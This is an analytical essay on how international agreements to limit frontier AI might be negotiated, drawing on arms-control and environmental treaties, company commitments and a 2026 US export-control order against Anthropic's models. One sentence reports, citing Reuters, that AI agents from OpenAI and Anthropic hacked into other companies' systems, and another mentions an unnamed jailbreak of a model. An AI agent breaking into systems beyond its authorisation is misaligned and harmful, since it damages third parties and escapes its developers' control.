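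Greater intensity can also either help or hurt a state. In the formula, caring more always pulls the result toward a state's own position, so halving A's intensity would lower the prediction from 4.3 to about 4.0. But in Moravcsik's reasoning, a government that badly wants an agreement makes more concessions, so A might get better terms if it cared less. The formula deals with how much a state cares about the terms, whereas Moravcsik's reasoning deals with how much it wants any agreement at all. A government frightened by an AI incident could care about both, and it is hard to say in advance which would matter more.

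### What great powers have agreed to restrict

Arms control provides separate evidence. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares ways of governing powerful technologies with the historical record. It finds that great powers have a strong record of restricting other states through non-proliferation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, prohibits most members from developing nuclear weapons and subjects them to inspections that the nuclear powers don't face. The paper finds no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

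Great powers find non-proliferation easier to accept because it preserves their lead. Cheating is also less dangerous, since a tenth nuclear-armed country changes the balance of power far less than the first. Monitoring goods that cross borders is less intrusive than monitoring what a rival does at home.

Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss three treaties that look like exceptions. The major powers agreed to give up biological weapons in 1972, but nuclear weapons were a better substitute, the convention had no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union violated it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them, and few people then thought weapons in space would be militarily effective. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses restricted a technology that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once the technology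 began to look viable.

Each of these explanations is reasonable, but together they make the claim hard to disprove. Emery-Xu and colleagues' own list of treaties includes the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, which had inspections, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an intrusive verification system. Both bound major powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues could answer that those powers had other missiles and other weapons. But nearly every weapon has some substitute, so the claim needs a criterion for substitutes that doesn't depend on whether states gave the weapon up.

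The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 raises the same problem, since it limited the battleships of the leading naval powers. Leicht argues that it became possible only once Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more naval power. On that reading, great powers can restrain themselves when their interests change, as the great-power account predicts.

For AI with military uses, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider four options potentially viable.

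| Option | How it would work | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation plus norms of use ("NPT+") | A few powers keep advanced AI, stop its spread and agree on how to use it, while outsiders share the economic benefits | Members may go on racing each other; excluded states resent the costs; members excuse violations by their friends |
| Verifiable limits | States cap AI development, and governments or an international body check compliance | Great powers have never accepted a comparable regime; inspectors may detect cheating too late; the leading state has to give up its lead |
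| International monopoly | One international body controls the most advanced AI | A similar plan for nuclear technology failed in the 1940s; a group of states could capture the body and exclude the rest |
| Hegemony | One actor gains a lead that nobody else can close | The leader could rewrite the international order without anyone's consent |

They think NPT+ is the most feasible option, although they say it is too soon to know which would be most effective. But NPT+ works best if the danger levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, an extra warhead was worth little, so they had little reason to keep racing. If each improvement in AI continues to bring a large advantage, members of the club will keep taking risks, and excluding other countries won't stop them. The agreement could be very strict for countries with no frontier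 developers and lenient for the ones that create most of the risk.

Verifiable limits would cover those risks, but they require more of the leading powers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would require both countries to limit their own development. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that caps may keep rivals close together and so make it more tempting to cheat or cut corners on safety. An international monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than caps, because inspectors would not have to check whether each state's training runs were permitted. But states would have to trust an international body with a technology that might affect their survival.

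### Observations that would favor one account

If the United States or China were the least willing party, both accounts would predict a weak AI agreement, so a weak agreement would not show which account is right. Cases where the two predictions differ are more useful.

| Observation | If the least willing state sets the terms | If great powers set the terms |
|---|---|---|
| A great power that is not the least willing party becomes more alarmed | The limit stays under the same ceiling | The text becomes stricter |
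| A weaker state that the others need rejects a text the great powers support | The text becomes weaker, or the talks fail | The state gives way, or the great powers move the talks elsewhere |
| One great power gains on another while preferences stay the same | No change, unless the ceilings move | The text shifts toward the rising power's position |
| The parties accept unequal duties | The states with heavier duties still gain from signing | Some of them would have preferred no agreement |

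The last row needs care, because a state that signs a lopsided treaty may have gained from it in ways outsiders don't see. One test, based on Gruber's argument, is to compare the state's position after signing with its position before the talks began. If it is worse off and signed because the others were going ahead, the great-power account explains the case better. If the others compensated it enough to leave it better off, the case fits Underdal's law, allowing for side payments.

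Researchers would also need to record what governments want before an agreement exists. Afterward, they could easily infer a low ceiling from a weak text or a high intensity from a strict one, but neither inference would test whether great powers' interests set the terms.

The Netherlands could be an informative case because it is not a great power, yet controls on chipmaking would be much weaker without it. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American export restrictions have targeted these machines. If the United States and China agreed on strict controls, then accepted looser ones because the Dutch refused to sign, that would support Underdal's account. If the Dutch government signed because it feared losing access to American technology or markets, that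 would support the great-power account.

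## The view that AI companies upset both accounts

Both accounts treat a state as a single actor that knows what it wants and can carry out what it promises. This is a fair approximation for nuclear missiles, which governments own, but private companies own the most capable AI models and employ the people who understand them. Both accounts therefore overlook how a company's decisions can change a state's bargaining power. If ASML moved its factories abroad, for example, the Dutch government would lose most of its bargaining power over chip controls, even if its goals stayed the same.

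Companies can affect an agreement by changing what their government is willing to sign, and later by making it easier or harder for the government to comply. They also make their own commitments, and they can move abroad or publish their models, which puts AI capability in countries that never joined.

### How a home veto changes what a government can sign

Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), described international bargaining as a game that governments play at two levels. At the international level, negotiators look for terms they can all accept. At home, each negotiator needs approval from people who could block the agreement. Putnam called this approval ratification. It may be a formal vote or something looser, such as the acquiescence of an industry that would have to carry out the terms. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would get approval at home,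 and countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

One of Putnam's main cases was the 1978 summit of leading industrial countries in Bonn. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to the world level. Putnam thought neither government would have done so without the summit, but each had influential people at home who already wanted the policy. So domestic politics can help a government agree to more, as well as limit what it can agree to.

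In the three-state example, A, B and C prefer limits of 8, 5 and 2, and C's ceiling keeps any first agreement at or below 4. Suppose B's legislature must approve the agreement, and B's AI companies have enough allies there to defeat any limit above 3. B's government would still accept anything up to 10, but B's win-set shrinks to limits from 0 to 3. If A makes the final offer, it can get a limit of only 3.

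| Home veto | Limit agreed | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B's companies block anything above 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C's companies block anything above 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A veto in C would have the same effect on the limit. Either veto helps C's government, which wanted a weak agreement anyway. Putnam pointed out that a small win-set can be a bargaining advantage, since a negotiator can truthfully tell the others that a worse deal would fail at home. B's government gets no such advantage, because its companies move the agreement away from the limit it wants.

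A home veto can also set a minimum strictness. After an AI accident, A's voters might reject any limit below 4 because they think a token treaty would reduce the pressure for a real one. If B's companies still block anything above 3, no agreement is possible, even though all three governments would have signed at 3.

Underdal's law can account for most of this if a state's ceiling means the strictest limit that both its government and its domestic veto holders accept. But the least willing party may then be a group of companies inside a state whose government already favors strict limits, and foreign diplomats will achieve little by persuading that government. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so an industry can block one by persuading slightly more than a third of them. A president can avoid the Senate with an executive agreement or a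 political declaration, but the next president can drop either more easily than a treaty.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects companies to use this influence against its own draft agreement. Companies in member states would have reason to lobby against joining because they would bear compliance costs that foreign competitors avoid. Companies in other countries would lobby their governments to stay out because they would keep the profits from a dangerous system while everyone shared the harm. MIRI advocates a halt, and it bases this prediction on the companies' incentives.

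Companies would keep lobbying after the agreement was signed, so how strict it stayed would depend partly on companies that are not parties to it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute that the parties raise once a condition meant to show that the risks have fallen is met. Companies with money at stake would work hard to meet that condition whether or not the risks had fallen. If the cap had a fixed expiry date instead, developers who expected it to lapse could spend the time until then preparing to scale up.

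### Promises that a government needs companies to keep

Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks an agreement because it can't get the terms approved at home. With AI, a government could also break an agreement involuntarily after ratifying it. If it agrees to a cap on training runs, it is promising that its companies won't exceed the cap, so it has to find out what they are training and be able to stop them. Some texts require less of governments. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, lets each party choose how to deal with the private sector.

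A dispute in June 2026 shows how much a government may depend on companies for information. US officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Anthropic's Fable 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the demonstration reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the operation of a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. The government and the developer were in the same country and still disagreed about how dangerous a finished model was. Two rival states judging each other's models would have less access and less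 reason to believe what they were told.

Governments also depend on the companies' staff. Rozenshtein warns that a control on a model's weights would shut out Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the researchers who might fix the problem that worried the government.

Even the companies don't fully control their systems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. A government can order a company to keep its models within agreed limits, but the order is effective only to the extent that the company can comply.

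### Commitments that companies make themselves

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The rule is strict in that it can stop development, but each company sets its own thresholds and nobody has legal power to enforce them.

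On July 28, 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Willison later counted 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stressed that the signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. The letter does not commit the signatories or their employers to anything.

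Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other two require other companies or governments to take part. Competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down might also face antitrust claims, which is one reason to want a government involved.

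On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to bring in an external auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the arrangement. The text is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

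The accord leaves most of the details to the companies. It neither creates a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*), although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. Basu (2026) summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

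The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and said they would aim for their board committees to meet by then. These dates make the accord more precise, but there is no stated penalty for missing one.

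| Commitment | Who made it | What they must do | Can it stop a model's development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework and keep risks below their own thresholds | Yes, if the company applies its own rule |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Nothing | No |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Not by itself |
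| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an external audit and a board committee | Not by itself |

The Seoul commitments set the strictest limit. They also have the widest coverage, since the signatories included Chinese and Korean companies. The accord is stronger on verification because an outsider examines the company's controls, although the company hires that outsider. None of the four can replace an agreement between states, because a company can withdraw its promise when its strategy changes and cannot make promises for its foreign competitors.

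### Researchers who move and models that anyone can download

A limit on AI development gives people a reason to work where it doesn't apply. MIRI notes that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so even a small number of them could add a lot to a project in a country outside the agreement. Its draft agreement would therefore require members to make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research anywhere in the world. Members would also pay for former AI developers to take up safer research, which would make it more expensive for other countries to hire them.

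These rules might deter a researcher who wants to go home one day, but they would do less to deter one who moves permanently to a country that refuses to extradite people. Moving an entire company is harder, because a company needs data centers and a continuing supply of chips as well as staff.

A company can also spread its capability without moving anyone, by publishing a model's weights in an open-weight release. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and modify copies, and neither the company nor its government can recall them. In 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some model weights under export control, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* records that the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

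Other developers can copy a model's capabilities even if the company that made it keeps the weights secret. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities this way. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

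An outsider with a downloaded model still needs a great many chips to train a better one, but it starts from a higher level and may be able to do dangerous things with the model it already has. The more capability outsiders can get this way, the less the members gain from restraining themselves. Countries that would not otherwise have been pivotal may then become pivotal because a company in a member state published a model's weights.

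### Whether companies always want weaker rules

In September 2026, some of the pressure from AI developers in Washington was for restraint, even though developers are usually assumed to push their governments toward weak agreements because any limit on training costs them money. Amodei called for the industry to pace its development, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Trump was less willing to support this than those executives were. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he dismissed the concerns as the work of "negative forces".

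The executives may have been sincere. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, but expects a less careful competitor to take over if their own company stops, has good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. All of them would still rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, and an enforced rule could make that happen.

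A purely selfish company might also ask for the same rule. If racing is expensive or exposes it to lawsuits, it gains when everybody slows down. It might gain more than its competitors do, since a large company can absorb the cost of audits better than a small one, and a leading company would benefit from a cap that keeps it ahead. Asking for an international framework can also earn a company goodwill with little risk of being constrained soon, because governments are unlikely to build one quickly. The requests may still be sincere, but they are weak evidence of what a company would accept if a government proposed a specific limit.

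Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is equally ambiguous. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A sincere company might conclude that pausing while a less careful one caught up would make nobody safer, but a selfish company would also drop the promise once keeping it threatened sales. The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a competitor's progress.

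Whatever its motive, Anthropic made its restraint conditional on what its competitors do. With no agreement in place, a government would see the company keep building and might wrongly conclude that Anthropic would oppose a binding limit on everyone.

A better test of motive is how a company responds to a rule that burdens it more than its competitors. The June dispute is close to such a test because officials singled out Anthropic's models. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. When the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, the company complied but said the order did not meet its standards for a transparent and fair statutory process. Sacks said Anthropic had earlier refused a request to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and had put its consumer product ahead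 of safety. But if the evidence was as thin as Anthropic claimed, a company sincere about safety would also have objected, so the episode doesn't establish Anthropic's motive.

Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than its signature on the accord, because the evaluators might find something embarrassing. The strength of this evidence depends on what they can see and publish. A company pausing while it is clearly ahead would be stronger evidence.

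The industry doesn't have a single preference. A cap on the size of training runs might ease competition for developers, but Nvidia sells the chips that larger runs require, so it would lose sales without getting that benefit. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, though that doesn't prove they opposed it. Treating "the AI industry" as one actor repeats the mistake that critics find in how the two accounts treat states.

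### The reply that states remain in charge

Defenders of the state-centered accounts can point to June 12, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that used export control law to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

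The government then set conditions for ending the ban. It first let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again, under a license that also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to terms quoted by Tech Policy Press. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate with it on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department said it could reimpose the restrictions. Fortune reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that the model had similar capabilities.

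These are substantial powers over companies that are said to escape state control. But the order restricted access to finished models, whereas most proposed agreements would limit training. Anthropic could cut off its customers by changing settings on its own servers, and anyone who tried to use the models could see the effect. A secret training run would be harder to stop because a government would first have to find it.

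The legal basis is also uncertain. According to Just Security, Commerce can privately notify a company by letter that it needs an export license, and officials have regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It is less clear that someone who sends a question to a model on an American server has received an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the user never sees the model's weights or code, and that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A company challenged the order in court on June 23. If the courts agreed with the company, the government would need new legislation before it could reliably promise other countries that it would restrict access this way.

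The ban hurt the United States as well. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors warned the ban was giving Chinese open-source competitors time to catch up, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. The government could shut down a model in an evening, but it had reasons to want the model available again, so Anthropic had some bargaining power even without a legal right to refuse.

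States can control chips more easily than software. In criticizing the June order, the R Street Institute argued that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because officials can track equipment by serial number but can't track software that way. That argument supports controls on chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a few plants. Three companies dominate the supply of the memory these chips need. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies acted together, no other country could produce the most advanced AI hardware. Existing chips in countries outside the agreement would also wear out and become obsolete.

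So a government can probably keep a promise about large training runs better than one about what happens to models after training. That advantage would shrink if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed, which MIRI thinks could happen over many years. Chip controls also give power mainly to the countries that host the suppliers. If states remain in charge, this small group will hold the power, which fits the great-power account better than the formal equality of Underdal's law. The Trump administration showed in June that it could restrain a frontier developer at a few hours' notice, and in September it chose a voluntary accord.

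## Whether reluctant states can be moved

A government that wants a stricter agreement than its partners can pay the reluctant ones, threaten them or go ahead without them. Governments have tried all three in treaties on pollution and weapons, and the results help distinguish the two accounts of who sets the terms. Cases where a payment left a reluctant state better off fit Underdal's law, while cases where a threat left it worse off fit the great-power account.

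| Treaty | Reluctant party | Lever | Resulting terms | Account that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | The European Community, then China and India | Trade bans against outsiders, a fund, delayed duties | Binding cuts, later a phase-out | Least willing state, with side payments |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | States that wanted to keep a nuclear option | Civil nuclear help, security guarantees, threats | A ban for most members but not for five nuclear powers | Great powers |
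| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical companies and their allies at home | A part in designing inspections, trade bans against outsiders | A total ban with inspections | Neither, without domestic politics |
| Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, 2001 | The United States | None that worked | No protocol | Both predict failure |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | The United States, Russia and China | Stigma | A total ban without them | Least willing state, if those three were not pivotal |
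| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | The nuclear-armed states | Stigma | A total ban without them | The same |

### Payments and trade bans in the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common refrigerants and aerosol propellants until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the twentieth century. The United States had asked for cuts of about 95 percent, while the European Community, whose companies exported CFCs, initially wanted little more than a cap on production. The agreement was much stricter than the Community's opening position, but governments may be willing to accept more than they first propose.

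The American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had long opposed regulation, but in 1986 it came out in favor of an international limit. By then it faced a real prospect of American rules that would bind it but not its European competitors, and it had a good chance of selling the substitutes. Scientific evidence mattered too. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify ending production, but within weeks, after an international panel had reported ozone losses, the company announced that it would stop. It is hard to say how much each motive counted. But DuPont's shift removed a likely domestic opponent of the treaty, and it came partly from the threat of national regulation, before any foreign government had offered anything.

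The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them and later to stop exporting CFCs to them, so a country without its own CFC industry risked losing its supply. Nearly every country joined, and members rarely had to carry out the threat, so its effect is hard to measure.

China and India used few CFCs but expected to make many refrigerators. The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, but both stayed out. In 1990 the members created a fund, financed by rich countries, to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Bernauer and colleagues think this kind of assistance explains much of the treaty's very high participation. The fund fits Underdal's law with side payments, since China and India could have undone the treaty later and rich countries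 paid them enough to make joining worthwhile. The trade bans fit the great-power account better, at least for small importing countries.

### Unequal duties in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from its ban on nuclear weapons. In return for accepting the ban, the other members got access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate about disarmament.

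Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the treaty as a contract in which the nuclear powers buy other states' restraint. A state that gives up nuclear weapons while its rival arms itself loses *z*, which is larger when the rivalry is more intense. Building its own weapons would cost *c*. If the nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out, the state joins when:

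*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*

For example, if *z* is 10, *c* is 3 and *d* is 2, the reward must be at least 5. A state in a milder rivalry, with a *z* of 4, would join without a reward. The nuclear powers could offer every state the same terms, but they would have to overpay all the others to attract the most reluctant one. They could also negotiate with each state separately, which wastes less money but takes far more diplomacy. Verdier concludes that the cheapest approach combines the two. States with low costs of compliance join on the treaty's terms alone, and states with intermediate costs get separate deals. The nuclear powers give up on the states with the highest costs and punish them for staying out.

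Mexico, Peru and Senegal ratified quickly, mainly to get fuel for research reactors. South Korea was harder to persuade. When it planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to cut off supplies for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed. At first, outsiders could buy nuclear fuel if they accepted inspections of only the plant that used it. The United States and the Soviet Union, which supplied almost all such fuel until 1977, closed this gap by requiring outsiders to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities.

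The sorting of countries is open to dispute. Verdier puts Sweden among those that needed only the treaty. Sweden's prime minister had told the Americans in 1963 that his country's decision would depend on whether West Germany got nuclear weapons, and the treaty kept West Germany from getting them. But Bell et al. (2023) cite scholars who count Sweden, along with West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, among the countries that Washington coerced or persuaded to abandon their programs.

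Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single actor, although two of them were enemies. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman tried to explain why the superpowers cooperated. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduces reviews of their work by four historians and political scientists. Coe and Vaynman combine two older theories. In one, most states accepted the treaty willingly because they preferred it to a world full of nuclear powers. In the other, the treaty was a cartel that the superpowers forced on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that most states did comply willingly, which left few enough holdouts for the superpowers to coerce. The superpowers had to collude, partly to share the burden and partly because either could otherwise have exploited the other's restraint. Both had learned from France and China how difficult an ally could become once it had its own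 bomb.

One of the reviewers, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, doubts this last step. He thinks the superpowers reached agreement because each could now destroy the other, and that Moscow worried far more about West Germany than about China. He accepts that they colluded but disagrees about why. The reason matters for AI because a shared fear of troublesome allies would arise under different conditions from a shared fear of destruction.

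The unequal duties and the use of threats favor the great-power account. But if most states preferred the treaty to no treaty, Underdal's law explains their signatures equally well, and only a handful of cases can distinguish the two explanations. Even with South Korea, the United States used payments as well as threats. The superpowers also sometimes put other goals ahead of nonproliferation. Hal Brands, another reviewer, quotes the American defense secretary Harold Brown saying that Washington would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear program "for the time being".

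### Why industry accepted chemical inspections but not biological ones

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, and an international body inspects members' chemical plants. The chemical industry's associations advised the negotiators, and companies hosted trial inspections despite the obvious risk that inspectors might learn trade secrets. The treaty's "managed access" rules let a site cover equipment or remove papers if it can satisfy the inspectors another way.

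Companies also stood to lose business if their country stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The American industry lobbied for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it entered into force. Congress then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member used its right to demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site. In practice, inspections are therefore less intrusive than the treaty allows.

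In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, began negotiating a protocol under which states would declare relevant facilities, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the approach behind it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the refusal to concerns about proprietary information. American officials also argued that inspectors would miss a state determined to cheat and might expose research on defenses against biological attack. The American drug industry had objected to routine visits for years. The other members could have gone ahead without the United States but did not, so its refusal was in practice enough to stop the protocol. Because the United States was both the most powerful state and the least willing, the failure doesn't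 show which of those two positions decides how strict an agreement becomes.

The two industries faced different inspections. A chemical arsenal takes large quantities of recognizable ingredients, and inspectors can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it. A biological weapon can be grown from the contents of a single vial, which may also be a company's most valuable trade secret. Inspectors would therefore have learned less from visiting a drug factory than a chemical plant, and the visit would have put the owner's secrets at greater risk. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the Bush administration that rejected the protocol was also skeptical of other arms control treaties.

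AI has features of both the chemical and drug industries. Like chemical plants, data centers for frontier training are large and use a lot of power, but a trained model is a file that a company guards as closely as a drug maker guards a strain. AI companies might therefore help design checks on computing hardware while opposing any that would expose their models. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more transparency when they think the risk is greater.

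### Strict treaties without the main powers

In the 1990s, landmine talks in a consensus-based disarmament forum made little progress. Canada and other supporters of a ban moved to a separate negotiation among willing states. The United States took part and asked for an exception for mines in Korea, but the others refused and it did not sign. The 1997 treaty bans antipersonnel mines completely and allows no reservations. More than 160 states have joined, but not the United States, Russia or China.

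Drezner's version of the great-power account does not easily explain why the text is much stricter than any of the three wanted. Underdal's law can explain it, because the supporters thought a ban worthwhile even if the largest military powers kept their mines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, whose participation had become pivotal for them.

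The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went further in the same direction. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it entered into force in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. By Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, it requires very little of its members, because nearly all of them had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its supporters hope that stigma will eventually change what the nuclear powers do.

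Countries without frontier developers could write a similar ban on dangerous AI. It might influence public opinion in the United States and China, and perhaps the choices of some companies and researchers. But the ban would be easy for its members to accept only because they weren't building the systems it prohibited.

### Whether stricter treaties attract fewer members

Bernauer and colleagues' earlier comparison of environmental treaties covers 211 treaties and protocols and the number of countries that had ratified each by 2006. They read the texts and recorded whether each contained certain kinds of provision. They then estimated how each kind changed the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long countries had had to ratify it.

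| Provision | Estimated change in ratifications | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Settlement of disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| The treaty's own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

They conclude that governments need not weaken a treaty to attract members. The Montreal Protocol, for example, has specific targets, monitoring and enforcement, as well as aid for developing countries. The model predicts 145 ratifications for the protocol, and it had 164.

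Because the coding is yes-or-no, a weak enforcement clause counts the same as a severe one, and Bernauer and colleagues can't rule out that most of these clauses were too weak to put anyone off. The figure for assistance to developing countries probably reflects more than the effect of the aid itself. As they acknowledge, negotiators tend to offer help when a treaty needs both rich and poor countries, and such treaties would attract many members anyway.

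A larger problem is that the data leave out failed negotiations. Bernauer and colleagues reply that if bargaining had removed everything most countries disliked, the surviving treaties would have similar numbers of members, but membership ranges from 1 to 180. Still, they think they probably underestimate how much specific targets deter countries, since negotiators may have softened the text in advance to win members. The biological weapons protocol is unusually well documented for a failure because talks collapsed after six years, when a full draft already existed. Talks that ended at the first meeting, or that no government dared to propose, are much harder to study. The treaties in this section therefore probably make the methods used to move reluctant states look more effective than they are.

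Agreements can also try to attract members by giving countries unequal duties. Castro (2013), in *Regime design and cooperation*, tested whether this works using 172 expert assessments of stages in 23 environmental regimes. Sorting countries into categories had no significant effect on the share of relevant countries that joined. Countries did ratify sooner, by 6.6 years on average when the central obligations differed between countries. Agreements with separate categories may also have done less to solve the problem, though the evidence was weak. Castro suggests that exemptions weaken the commitments and that exempt countries lobby to keep their exemptions. Unequal duties can also drive away the countries with the heavier share. American senators opposed the Kyoto Protocol partly because it set no binding limits for developing countries.

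### Barrett's case for the trade-off

The economist Scott Barrett gave a theoretical reason to expect that treaties that demand more will have fewer members. No world government enforces treaties, so each country has to prefer staying in to leaving.

Suppose there are 100 identical countries. A country that restrains itself loses 9, and its restraint gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. No country restrains itself alone, because it would lose 9 and gain only 2. If *k* countries restrain themselves together, each of them has a net gain of 2*k* − 9, which is positive once *k* reaches 5.

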